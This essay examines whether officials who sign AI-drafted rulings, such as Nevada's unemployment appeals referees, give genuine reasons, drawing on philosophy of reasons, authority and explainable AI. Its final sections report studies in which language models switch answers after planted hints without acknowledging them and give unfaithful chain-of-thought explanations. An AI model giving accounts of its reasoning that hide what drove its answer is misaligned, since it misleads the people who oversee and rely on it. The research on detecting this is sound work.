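# Whether people who act on AI advice can give genuine reasons for their decisions

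## What it means to give a genuine reason

Officials, judges, doctors and company directors often have to explain their decisions to the people they affect. This duty usually presupposes that the person giving the explanation also worked out the answer, which can be false when an AI system supplies it. For example, a referee who decides appeals over unemployment benefits might hold a hearing and, a few minutes later, receive an AI-drafted ruling with findings of fact, citations to the statute and a recommendation to deny the claim. She signs it, and the claimant receives a page of reasons under her name. Those may be the reasons on which she decided, or she may have signed for some other reason, such as trust in the system or a long queue of cases.

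### The Nevada programme

The example has a real counterpart in Nevada. *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's entry for a government technology award, describes an AI tool that reads hearing transcripts and documents, picks out the relevant law and writes a summary with a recommended outcome. The tool runs on a Google cloud service. According to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* (2024), the plan was for software to fetch passages from a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals, which a language model would use to write a recommendation. A referee who agreed would sign the document and issue it as the decision; otherwise, the referee would revise it and the department would investigate the discrepancy.

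The best-known claim about the programme is that it cuts the average time to review a hearing and write it up from three hours to five minutes. Carl Stanfield, the department's IT administrator, gave both figures in *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* (The Nevada Independent, 2024), but the five minutes for the AI to issue a ruling left out the human check. In *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (Route Fifty, 2025), he gave two minutes for the AI's draft and another three to five for the referee's check. In *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* (The Nevada Independent, March 2026), a department spokesperson said human review can add 10 to 30 minutes, while officials put the work without AI at 10 minutes to several hours. On those numbers, a simple appeal could take longer with the tool than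 without it.

The programme also started later than its publicity suggests. The department wrote in its 2025 award entry that decision times had already fallen by up to 75%. But in March 2026 The Nevada Independent reported that the department had been testing the tool on old appeals and planned to start using it in the coming weeks, so the 75% probably describes trials rather than rulings that claimants received. In those tests the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed some of the documents. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, said that both faults were fixed. The contract with Google required that state workers judge 90% of the tool's drafts correct.

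*Lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (Lyle, 2026) reports that the department had begun using AI in appeals by September 2026. In the same article, state senator Dina Neal complained that nobody had reviewed where the system failed or where automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough checking, might have occurred. Without such a review, it is hard to know what Nevada's referees do with the drafts, and the referees described below are invented.

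### Three meanings of "reason"

Suppose an employer fired a warehouse worker for missing three shifts, and the law denies benefits to people fired for misconduct. The file contains an attendance log and a written warning. At the hearing, the worker testified that his supervisor had phoned and told him to stay home. The AI drafted a decision denying the claim on the ground that he missed the shifts without permission after a warning.

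Philosophers use the word "reason" for at least three things relevant to this case. A *normative reason* is a fact that counts in favour of a decision, whether or not the decider acted on it. The written warning is a normative reason for denial even if nobody opens the file. A *motivating reason* is the consideration the decider acted on, and it can be false. If the AI invented the warning and the referee believed it, "he had a warning" was her motivating reason but not a normative one, because there was no warning. An *explanatory reason* is anything that helps explain the decision. These include motivating reasons, but also things the referee never weighed, such as the backlog, her tiredness at four in the afternoon, or seeing the word "denied" at the top of the draft before she had formed a view.

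A *genuine reason* is a stated reason that is also a motivating reason of the person who states it. It need not be a good reason. If a referee writes that she denied a claim because the worker was rude to her, and that is why she denied it, her reason is genuine even though it is a terrible one. An excellent reason that played no part in the decision is not genuine, and most of the trouble with AI advice comes from people stating reasons of this kind.

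### The basing relation

Epistemologists call the link between a belief and the grounds on which a person holds it the *basing relation*, and the idea also applies to decisions. A person can have a good ground for a decision without basing the decision on it. For example, a juror might hear conclusive evidence of guilt but convict because he dislikes the defendant's accent. The philosopher Donald Davidson observed in 1963 that a person can likewise have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. He argued that in such a case the reason does not cause the act.

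A causal account suggests testing whether the decision would change if the ground were removed. For example, would the referee still deny the claim if the attendance log turned out to belong to a different employee? The test is useful but inexact. If the referee decided on two grounds and thought each was enough, removing either one would not change her decision. A ground can also cause a decision in the wrong way. If reading about the missed shifts reminds the referee of her unreliable brother, and she denies the claim out of irritation, the missed shifts caused her decision, but not because she took them as evidence of misconduct.

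For this reason some philosophers require, in addition to the causal condition or in place of it, that the person take the ground to support the conclusion. On its own, this requirement is too weak. A referee who signs a draft unread, then looks at the log the next morning and judges that it supports the draft's conclusion, would meet it, although the log played no part in her signing. From that morning on, her *belief* that the claim fails may well rest on the log, but the decision she issued the day before still does not. The order of events therefore matters for decisions in a way that it need not for beliefs, because a check made after signing cannot supply the reason for signing.

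### Four referees

Four referees, Adler, Baker, Cruz and Doyle, receive the same draft in the warehouse case, and all of them sign.

Adler held the hearing, did not believe the story about the phone call, and had decided to deny the claim before the AI's draft arrived with the same result. If she writes down the missed shifts, the warning and her disbelief, those reasons are genuine, and the AI had no influence on the outcome. Her position may not be rare, because Nevada's referees conduct the hearings themselves. But if she signs the AI's draft unchanged, and it is based on the log and leaves out the phone call, the conclusion is still her own but the explanation omits the point she thought decided the case.

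Baker has no settled view when she reads the draft. She opens the transcript and the log, checks the date of the warning, asks herself whether the phone call would excuse the absences if it happened, and comes to think that the draft is right on the facts it lists. Her reasons are *adopted reasons*, meaning that something else supplied them first, and she has checked them and now decides on them. If the log proved false, she would change her mind, whatever the AI recommended. Her stated reasons are therefore genuine on the account of basing given above, though it is harder to say how much checking and understanding adoption requires. In a mixed case, Baker's confidence would come partly from the file and partly from the system's record. She would then have two motivating reasons, and a decision that mentioned only the file would be true but incomplete.

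Cruz does not open the file. She signs because the system is usually right, and she writes exactly that. This is a *reliance reason*, one based on the system's dependability rather than the facts of the case. It is genuine because she acted on it, but it doesn't explain why the worker's claim failed. She would have given the same reason whatever the log contained, as long as the recommendation was the same. She would also sign the drafts that state workers would judge wrong, which would be one in ten for a tool that only just met Nevada's contractual standard.

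The same thing leads Doyle and Cruz to sign, but Doyle's decision cites the missed shifts and the written warning. Every fact in it is true, and together they justify the denial, but none of them led her to sign. She has given normative reasons that are not her motivating reasons, so they are not genuine. The worker cannot tell this from the document, because it may match Baker's decision word for word.

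The flaw in Doyle's explanation depends on whether she knows that she signed on trust. If she knows this and presents the facts to make the decision look considered, they are a *pretext*, a stated reason that the speaker knows is not the real one. If she sincerely believes that she weighed the log, perhaps because she skimmed the draft and now remembers its contents as her own thinking, she *confabulates*, or gives a sincere but ungrounded account of why she decided. Psychologists have induced confabulation in ordinary people, so this second case is plausible.

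*Rationalization* is broader than either. It covers any justification that someone composes after reaching a conclusion on other grounds, whether or not they know it. Doyle rationalizes if she settles on signing and then builds a case from the file. An AI draft supplies the justification together with the conclusion, so she doesn't have to compose one, and this may make the lapse harder for her to notice. A rule that officials must be honest about their reasons could deter pretext, but it does little about confabulation, because people who confabulate already think they are being honest.

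### What the duty to give reasons is for

If Doyle's facts are true and sufficient, it is fair to ask what the worker has lost. The answer depends on why institutions demand reasons, which they do not always do. In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, an essay on generative AI in public administration, law professor Pasquale (2025) accepts that a camera image is enough explanation for a red-light ticket, and that nobody needs an elaborate account of a decision about a sport fishing licence, provided there is a person to appeal to. He thinks such simple, low-stakes cases are relatively rare, and he finds many ambiguous terms and judgment calls in Nevada's unemployment rules.

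One purpose of giving reasons is to improve the decision. When the referee tries to write down an argument that seemed sound in the hearing room, she may find that it fails or notice that a document is missing. This benefit comes from the effort, so Adler gets it if she writes and Baker gets it if she checks, but Doyle does not. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the promised savings arise only if the review is "very cursory". Her claim is too strong for long cases, since half an hour of careful checking still saves time on an appeal that would otherwise take several hours, but the department's own later figures support it for short ones.

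However, Pasquale cites the legal scholar Adam Samaha, who has defended some rubber-stamping as a way to reach decent decisions at tolerable cost when officials have too much work. If the AI is more accurate than a hurried referee, claimants might do better under Doyle than under a tired Baker. But this is a defence of relying on the system, which Cruz does openly, and not of Doyle describing her reliance as something else.

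Giving reasons also shows respect for the person affected by the decision. In *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue that giving adequate reasons is a significant part of respecting an individual's agency. In their view, it is therefore morally objectionable for agencies to use predictions that no human can verify independently, though the efficiency of such predictions can sometimes outweigh the objection. A referee can verify the Nevada drafts by comparing the findings with the transcript and the citations with the statute, but she may skip that check. Doyle's worker does get an explanation he can follow. Suppose, though, that he finds a phone record that proves his supervisor's call. From Baker's reasons, he could correctly learn what the outcome depended on and so why the record matters. He would conclude the same about Doyle's decision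 from her reasons, but he would be wrong, because she never considered the call.

Reasons also let other people review a decision. Pasquale describes accountability as giving an account of how and why an official acted, which a supervisor, a court or the public can then examine. This is still partly possible in Doyle's case, since anyone can compare her stated facts with the file. Further review depends on how much the reviewer is allowed to reconsider. Elizabeth Carmona, a senior attorney at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a Nevada district court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's on questions of fact. Such deference makes sense when the referee has weighed the evidence. But if Doyle signs a finding that the AI invented, she has not weighed the evidence, and the court may not weigh it either. Pasquale asks for more than careful checking. He argues that in many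 cases a human should articulate the reasons in response to the applicant's arguments, which would mean that even Baker owes the worker an answer about the phone call.

Finally, reasons limit discretion. Jerry Mashaw, whom Sarid and Ben-Zvi quote, describes the history of American administrative law as the progressive submission of power to reason. A referee who writes that three missed shifts after a warning amount to misconduct commits herself to saying the same about the next worker with that record. But a ground that did not affect the first decision does little to constrain the second. Doyle would sign the opposite ruling next week if the system produced one with equally respectable facts. Legal systems turn these purposes into different duties, some judged by the written reasons and others by whether the official thought about the case.

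### Why it matters for AI safety

An AI that only advises seems safer than one that acts, in part because a person decides whether to follow its advice. That person can refuse, and if she follows the advice, others can ask her why. Nevada's department argues similarly in its award entry that the referees' full authority over every final decision protects against the risks of full automation.

How much protection this gives depends on whether the person can answer with genuine reasons. Baker would catch an invented warning letter, because she went to look for it. Cruz would miss it, but because she is candid, an auditor would know to examine the system. Doyle's decisions are in one respect worse than fully automated rulings, since the files record human checks that never took place. Those records can mislead the people who monitor the tool. The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and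 Rehabilitation expects its referees' decisions and feedback to refine the AI over time, and under the plan Gizmodo reported, the department would investigate whenever a referee disagreed with a draft. If every referee worked like Doyle, there would be no disagreements to investigate, and the feedback would only repeat the system's own recommendations.

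## Whether "the system recommended it" is a reason

Cruz, the referee who signs without opening the file, writes that the system recommended denial and is usually right. Many claimants would call that an evasion, but there is a serious argument that she has given a good reason:

1. On claims of this kind, the system is right more often than the referee.
2. A person who wants to decide correctly should follow the source that is right more often.
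3. The system's recommendation is therefore a reason for the referee to deny the claim.
4. If she denies it for that reason, she is honest when she says so.

The argument depends mostly on the system's accuracy and on the advice to follow whichever source is more accurate. Philosophers developed versions of that advice long before anyone applied it to software.

### Raz on following a better judge

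The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of when one person should let another's judgment replace their own. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he defends the service conception, on which authorities serve people by helping them do what they already had reason to do. Its central claim, the *normal justification thesis*, is that the normal way to justify someone's authority over you is to show that you would comply better with the reasons that already apply to you if you treated their directives as authoritative (Darwall, *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, 2011). In the warehouse case, those reasons include the missed shifts, the written warning and the supervisor's phone call, if it happened. Cruz could argue that she responds to such facts better by following the drafts than by weighing them herself.

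Raz also thought that an authority's directive gives people a *pre-emptive reason*, which replaces some of their other reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), revised in 2025, divides this into a reason to do as directed and a reason not to act on certain competing considerations. The first is *content-independent*, meaning that it comes from the source of the directive, whatever the directive requires. The second has limits. A manager's instruction may exclude an employee's view that another task would be more efficient, but not the fact that the task is dangerous.

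Letting a recommendation replace the reasons behind it avoids counting those reasons twice. Suppose the draft recommends denial because of the missed shifts and the warning. If the referee weighs the shifts, the warning and the recommendation as three separate points against the worker, she gives the shifts and the warning too much weight, because the recommendation already reflects them.

Raz's account needs some adjustment to fit an AI adviser. The encyclopedia distinguishes practical authorities, whose directives are reasons for action, from theoretical authorities, whose judgments are reasons for belief. A doctor making a diagnosis is a theoretical authority. The Nevada draft is at most a theoretical authority too, because the referee has authority over the decision. The draft can give her a reason to believe that the claim fails, and her own duty to decide correctly then gives her a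 reason to deny it.

Darwall objects that better compliance is the wrong kind of reason for authority. A chess player who would win more games by copying an engine's moves has a reason to copy them, but doesn't wrong the engine by ignoring it. This objection doesn't defeat Cruz's argument, since she claims to have a reason, not an obligation, but it does mean she can't tell the worker that she had to follow the draft.

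Raz's account also has a *knowability condition*, which Placani describes in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* as requiring that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. So even if the Nevada tool were accurate, Cruz would need evidence of that, and Senator Neal's complaint was that nobody had reviewed where it failed. Similarly, according to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), an AI tool is a legitimate authority for a task when its users sufficiently understand what it can and cannot do. Most people understand a calculator well enough to meet this requirement, even if they don't know how its circuits work. A referee who knows only that colleagues speak well of the drafts does not understand the Nevada tool well enough.

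### Believing what a system reports

Most of what people know comes from others, through what epistemologists call *testimony*. Epistemologists disagree about whether a listener needs independent evidence that a speaker is reliable or may believe the speaker unless there is some ground for doubt. Some also think that a speaker who testifies vouches for what they say, which software cannot do in the ordinary sense. But a thermometer can give someone a good reason to believe that it is cold without vouching for anything. Similarly, *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) argues that some AI systems can be epistemic authorities because authority depends on being in a better position to get the answer right. On rival views, an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate its reasons.

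The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's idea of pre-emption from action to belief. As *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (Jäger, 2016) describes her view, someone who learns that an authority believes something should believe it too, and should replace all their earlier reasons with the fact that the authority believes it. The main argument for this is that if a source has a better track record than you, you are more likely to lose accuracy than gain it when you depart from its verdict because of your own view.

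Jäger thinks Zagzebski's rule goes wrong when the person and the authority already agree. Adler is in that position, because she decided to deny the claim before the draft arrived. If she followed the rule, she would set aside the log, the warning and her doubts about the phone call, and hold her conclusion because the system had reached it. She would lose the reasons that the worker could examine and be left with the same reason as Cruz. This is a serious drawback for an official who owes an explanation, even if the rule makes her decisions more accurate.

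Lange also rejects full pre-emption for AI. He worries that a system's good record makes it look infallible, so that users assume it has already taken their own doubts into account. He proposes that a recommendation should be a contributory reason, which users combine with what they know. He thinks users should defer by default, but withhold or revisit their deference if the question lies outside the system's validated domain, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or they have information that the system plausibly did not consider.

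That last instruction brings his proposal closer to pre-emption than its name suggests, since a referee who finds none of the four problems follows the draft. It still differs from pre-emption because she has to look for the problems first. In tests, the Nevada tool sometimes missed documents, so she has to compare the draft with the file to know whether she has information that the tool missed. Cruz does not make this comparison, so on Lange's account she defers too early, even if the draft is correct.

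Pre-emption also has recent defenders. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann argues that laypeople should not use their own reasons about a subject when an expert has spoken on it, even when the expert's judgment strikes them as outrageous. The argument is plausible for a patient who has read two web pages about a tumour, but weaker for an unemployment referee, who knows the law, heard the witness and may have better evidence than the tool on the question that decides the case.

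### Reliable systems that nobody can explain

Medicine has the most developed defence of relying on a system without understanding it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They also performed radical mastectomies on the plausible theory that removing more tissue would prevent cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that it was false. In both cases, testing whether the treatment worked was a better guide than being able to explain it. London (2018), in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, adds that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability at diagnosis and prediction and undervalue statistical methods that often outperform them. If that is also true of referees, their confidence in their own judgment is weak evidence against the system.

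Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, turn this into a general account called *computational reliabilism*. On this view, people are justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produced them, even if nobody can follow the process. In their example, medical staff can trust the chemotherapy dose a program calculates because the program is reliable. Four kinds of evidence bear on its reliability: checks against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether results depend on quirks of the model, a history of successful and unsuccessful use, and the judgment of experts.

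They are sceptical that explanation software can do the same job. Such software might show a doctor a heat map of the parts of a mole that supposedly led to a diagnosis of skin cancer. But the doctor would need a reason to trust the heat map, which comes from another process that she cannot inspect. They still count transparency as one useful sign of reliability.

This is a good defence of Cruz's *belief* that the claim probably fails. However, Durán and Jongsma deny that reliability is enough to justify acting on a result. They argue that doctors must still deliberate rather than blindly follow even a reliable system's recommendations. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, starting with this gap between justified belief and justified action.

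A system's reliability also depends on where people use it and what they use it for. Durán and Jongsma note that IBM's Watson for Oncology differed in reliability between a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital. In another case, a model ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The ranking was accurate because hospitals sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, but it would have been dangerous as advice about who could safely go home. Cruz therefore needs to know how reliable the tool is on claims like the one in front of her.

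### A record of 1,000 claims

Suppose a department tests its system on 1,000 old claims, and the system is right on 920 of them. In 50 of the claims, the worker said that a supervisor had told him to stay home. The system is right on only 30 of these, so it is right on 890 of the other 950.

| What the referee knows about the claim | Claims in the record | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about this feature | 1,000 | 920 | 92% |
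| It has the feature | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| It lacks the feature | 950 | 890 | about 94% |

All three figures are correct, and "it is usually right" fits each of them. If Cruz knows nothing about the claim except that it resembles the ones in the test, 92% is a sensible estimate. Once she knows that the worker testified about a phone call, she should use 60%, and writing 92% in her decision would be misleading. If she has checked and found no such testimony, she can be slightly more than 92% confident.

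To use the lower figure, she needs to know that this worker mentioned a phone call and that the system does badly when workers do. She could learn about the call from the hearing or the file, but she could learn about the system's weakness only if the department broke down its results by type of claim. If it published only the overall figure, a referee could in good faith report 92% for a type of claim that the system gets right about 60% of the time. Even the 60% is uncertain, because it comes from only 50 claims. By a standard statistical method, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 72%.

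What the system recommends can also change the estimate. Suppose the system recommended denial in 400 of the 1,000 claims, and 70 of its 80 mistakes were wrongful denials. It would then be right on 330 of its 400 denials, or about 83%. Cruz would know this much about the claim just from seeing that the draft was a denial, without opening the file.

None of these figures shows that the system is more reliable than the referee. That would require testing both on the same claims, against a standard more reliable than either. Nevada's contract measured the tool by whether state workers judged its drafts correct. If those workers are no more careful than the referees, their judgments show how often the tool agrees with people like the referees, but can't show that it outperforms them. Judgments from a panel with ample time, or the results of later appeals, would be better evidence.

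Suppose the department runs such a test, and unaided referees are right on 800 of the 950 ordinary claims and 40 of the 50 with a phone call. Their total of 840 is well below the system's 920. But referees who followed the system on ordinary claims and decided the phone-call claims themselves would get 890 plus 40, or 930. A person with a worse record can therefore improve on a better source if she knows where that source tends to fail. The track-record argument would seem to favour signing every draft, but only because it is based on overall scores, which leave out this option.

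The gain is only ten claims in a thousand, and finding the phone-call claims takes time, so a department with a long queue might decide not to do it. But for the 50 workers concerned, the chance of a correct decision rises from 60% to 80%.

The comparison can also change over time. Lange warns that experts who always defer may lose the skill to check the system. If referees stopped deciding phone-call claims, they might eventually judge them no better than the system does. The system would then be at least as reliable as the referees on every kind of claim, but partly because the referees had become worse.

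### What the claimant can do with the answer

Even when the system is the better judge, Cruz's explanation may be of little use to the worker. Her reason is content-independent, so she could paste the same sentence into every decision she signs. That is convenient for someone who has to act on a directive, but the worker wants to know what about his case led to the denial.

The claimant also has to decide whether to appeal and what to say. Baker's reasons would point him to the record of his supervisor's call, but from Cruz he learns only that a system with a good track record recommended against his claim. He could argue that the system does badly on claims like his, but he would need the department's test results to know that.

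A defender of Cruz could say that the worker still learns from an honest reliance reason that nobody weighed his testimony, which may be his best ground for complaint. Doyle's list of facts hides this. So the objection shows that Cruz's reason is incomplete, but it doesn't support replacing it with Doyle's.

### Questions that accuracy does not settle

Some parts of a decision have no correct answer until somebody makes a value judgment. Suppose everyone accepts that the phone call took place, but the caller did not give his name and the worker did not check who he was. Whether it was misconduct to stay home depends partly on how much care an employer can fairly expect from its staff. If a system scores 92% on test cases like this, the score measures how often it agreed with whoever marked the test.

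Durán and Jongsma describe a medical example in which an algorithm detects that a premature baby has an increased risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to be safe. Others, also to be safe, would wait for the first symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups can fully accept the prediction and still disagree about what to do. Similarly, a program that ranks treatments by how much they extend life is little use to a patient who cares more about avoiding pain, however accurate its estimates are.

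Lawmakers and courts can settle some of these questions in advance. If a binding ruling says that employees may rely on an anonymous call, a system could be very good at spotting the claims the ruling covers. The referee would be relying on the system to apply a standard chosen by someone with the power to set it. Where no such standard exists, somebody still has to make the choice, and the system's past accuracy doesn't give the referee a reason to choose one way rather than the other.

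Accuracy scores also contain a value judgment, because they count every mistake equally. A wrongful denial may leave a family without rent money, while a wrongful payment costs the state money it might recover. A referee who thinks wrongful denials are much worse could reasonably prefer a system that scores 90% and rarely denies valid claims to one that scores 92% but often denies them.

### The comparison with human experts

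The best reply on Cruz's behalf is that people in responsible positions routinely defer to experts. A judge accepts a pathologist's estimate of the time of death without being able to repeat the examination. Company law allows directors to rely on experts within limits. Durán and Jongsma point out that doctors use MRI scanners whose workings they cannot fully explain, and remain responsible for how they use them. It would be odd to let an official rely on a person to answer a question but forbid her to rely on more accurate software.

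One difference is that the judge can question the pathologist. She can ask whether a cold room would change the estimate, whether anyone measured the temperature, and what the other side's expert has missed. She can then test the opinion against the facts of the case and cite more than the pathologist's qualifications in her written reasons. Experts are not always good at explaining their opinions. An experienced radiologist may spot a tumour without being able to say how she recognised it, and people can be mistaken about how they reached a judgment. But a court can give an opinion less weight if it finds the expert's answers unconvincing, which it could not do if it had only the expert's success rate.

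A referee can also question a language model, and it will usually produce a fluent answer, but that answer may not be a *faithful explanation*, an accurate account of what produced the recommendation. The philosopher Kevin Baum and colleagues have argued for systems that give reasons along with their recommendations. The referee could check those reasons against the file even if they were not faithful, but she would then be doing what Baker does instead of relying on the system's record alone.

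Different experts also make different mistakes. If twenty referees each consulted a different expert, a worker with an unusual case would have some chance of reaching one who understood it. If the referees all use the same AI system, any weakness it has affects every claim of that kind, and a second referee who reviews the denial with the same system may get the same wrong answer. This is a reason to be more careful about relying on one AI system than on an equally accurate human expert.

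Finally, the judge usually defers to the pathologist on one question and decides the rest of the case herself. Cruz lets the system decide the credibility of the witness, the meaning of misconduct and the outcome. She would be in a stronger position if she used the system only to calculate how many weeks of benefit the worker could claim, and wrote that she had done so.

### When a reliance reason is enough

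A reliance reason, such as "the system is usually right", is genuine only if the person signed because they trusted the system, whether or not it deserves that trust. Suppose Cruz learns that the system is right on only 60% of phone-call claims, but keeps signing those drafts because she has forty more to get through. Her motivating reason is then her workload. If she still writes that she signed because the system is usually right, she is giving a pretext, or confabulating if she believes that was her reason.

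Whether her reason is also a good one depends on evidence about how well the system handles claims like this one. If the system has been tested, the claim is ordinary and there is no sign of a problem, the recommendation gives her real support for thinking that the claim fails. It gives her much less if she knows that the claim belongs to a group the system handles badly. If nobody has tested the system properly, she has little more than its reputation to go on.

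The system's recommendation can be a genuine and good reason for Cruz's decision and still fall short of what she owes the worker. It may be enough for calculating a weekly payment, but not where the worker is entitled to know which facts decided his case or to have the argument he made at the hearing answered. Cruz could truthfully mention the system's record in a decision that covers those points, but she cannot honestly write the rest without reading the file and making up her own mind about it.

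## Whether reasons supplied by an AI can become a person's own

Baker checks the draft's grounds against the file, signs it, and gives those grounds as her own reasons. It is not yet clear how much she has to do before they count as hers, or whether it matters if the draft misdescribes what led the system to recommend denial.

### Why a responsible person needs an explanation

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people who decide with an AI system's help often need to know the system's reasons. In their example, Herbert is a human resources manager whose company uses a system to rank job applicants. The system gives a low rank to April, a Black woman. Their argument has five steps:

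1. When a decision may seriously wrong someone, there should be a person whom others can fairly blame for it.
2. If the system decides alone, there is often no such person, so a human should often make the final decision.
3. A person is directly responsible for a decision only if they are in a position to know what they are doing, under the descriptions that matter.
4. Without an explanation of the system's recommendation, the human is often not in that position.
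5. The human therefore often needs an explanation, and one that gives reasons is especially suitable.

Baum and colleagues support the first step by pointing out that the prospect of blame makes people more careful, and that April should be able to demand an apology from someone. The second step relies on developers being hard to blame, since they may have been unable to foresee a biased result or may have built the least biased system possible. Baum and colleagues call the lack of anyone to blame a *responsibility gap*, and accept that some gaps are tolerable when the stakes are low or there is no time for a human to step in.

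The third step is the *epistemic condition* on responsibility. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April. But if the system marked her down for her race and gender, and he had good grounds to think it unbiased, he does not know that he is discriminating against her. So he is not responsible for the discrimination, even though he made the final decision.

Herbert's position is worse if he disagrees with the system. Suppose he has read the applications and put April in his top three because of her experience, her grades at Yale and her foreign language. These reasons are good but not conclusive, and the system leaves her out. It may be biased, or it may have picked up a pattern he missed, for example that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which, so whatever he decides is arbitrary. He could follow the system only when its choices match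 his, but then it would add nothing to his decisions.

An explanation that gives reasons would show Herbert whether he and the system disagree about a fact, such as how much experience April has, or about what a fact implies. In one version of the case, April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The system gives April's degree no value because of the bribe, and also treats the bribe as evidence against April's integrity. Herbert, who is unscrupulous in this version, also discounts the degree but thinks a rich, well-connected family would be good for the company. If he learned only that the system would have recommended April without the bribe, he could not tell how the bribe had counted against her.

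Baum and colleagues use "reasons" loosely here. A system's motivating reasons are any information that helps determine its output, even if the system is unaware of it. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue in *The Reasons of AI Systems* that it is sometimes fitting to explain AI outputs this way.

The fourth step is the easiest to challenge, because Herbert can settle some disagreements without knowing how the system works. Baum and colleagues concede that track records sometimes help, though both sides' records may be equally good or hard to measure. Herbert could also look up how long earlier employees with backgrounds like April's stayed. If most stayed for years, he would have a good reason to keep her on the list, whatever produced the ranking. But he needs a true account of what drove the system's recommendation to find out whether he would be discriminating by following it. An explanation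 that cited her work history would falsely reassure him if her race had made the difference.

### How AI explanations are made

*Feature-attribution methods* score each part of the input for its influence on the output. One of them, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the system on them and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula approximates the system's output for similar cases, and its weights show which features mattered. In an example from Baum and colleagues, LIME might show that a program labelled a picture "wolf" because there was snow in it.

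Another method, SHAP, uses *Shapley values*, which come from game theory and divide a payoff among players. In its basic form, it adds the features in every possible order and averages the change each one makes. Suppose a system gives a claim a denial score of 1 if the worker both missed shifts and had a warning, and 0 otherwise. If SHAP adds the missed shifts first, they change nothing, and the warning then raises the score from 0 to 1. In the other order, the missed shifts raise the score. Each feature's average change is therefore 0.5.

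A second system that simply adds 0.5 for each feature would get the same explanation. But if the warning were forged, the first system's score would drop to 0 and the second's only to 0.5. The referee can't tell from the explanation which system she has. More generally, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues note in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) that these methods show which features influenced a prediction but not what associations the system has learned.

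A language model writes an explanation the same way it writes any other text, by repeatedly generating a likely next word or part of a word. This process doesn't guarantee that the explanation matches the computation behind the answer. If the explanation comes after the answer, the model may generate a plausible case for the answer it has already given.

Many recent models write out reasoning steps, called a *chain of thought*, before giving an answer. The steps can influence the answer, but coming first does not prove that they did. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes a test that cuts the steps short and checks whether the answer changes. If it stays the same, the answer was probably settled before the model wrote the remaining steps. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research on models' internal activity that found answers fixed early while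 the reasoning text continued. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) describes a second kind of failure, in which the steps look coherent but have no real connection to the question or the answer.

### Testing whether explanations are faithful

Most researchers test a model's explanation by changing the question and checking whether the explanation reflects what changed the answer. They cannot simply compare the explanation with the model's internal process, which is too complex to read directly.

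In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) added hints towards a wrong answer to 498 multiple-choice questions and gave them to 12 openly available reasoning models. According to one hint, a Stanford professor favoured the answer; according to another, the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Written hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. The models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of these runs, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. For the hint about an earlier conversation, the rate was 35.5%. These percentages are approximate, since a different scoring method raised the overall rate to 82.6%.

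An official may see the final answer but not the reasoning before it. In a rough keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Some final answers may have been too short to mention the hint, since the prompt asked the model to choose an option.

Afolabi and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. When they added a line naming a wrong option as correct, the models chose it 74% to 85% of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the line in about half of these cases, but the other models' explanations almost never did.

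The same researchers had each model support its reasoning steps with quotations from the question, then blanked out the quotations one at a time. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi ran a similar test in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), using six models and 150 medical questions. Removing a clinical concept that the model had cited changed the answer 23.3% of the time (21.2% for correct answers and 39.8% for incorrect ones).

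The deletion results are weaker evidence than they appear. If four symptoms all point to the same disease, a good doctor would give the same diagnosis with any one of them removed, but this test would count all four as irrelevant. That may be partly why the cited concepts seemed to matter less when the answer was correct, since easy questions often contain several good clues. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that deleting one step at a time misses combinations. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) also describes their study as workshop-scale and limited to multiple-choice questions, which are very different from a written ruling.

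Planted hints and deletions are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues used ordinary questions in reversed pairs in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, and separately whether the salt flat is south of the river. It usually answered no to both. It justified one answer by comparing hemispheres and the other by claiming that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

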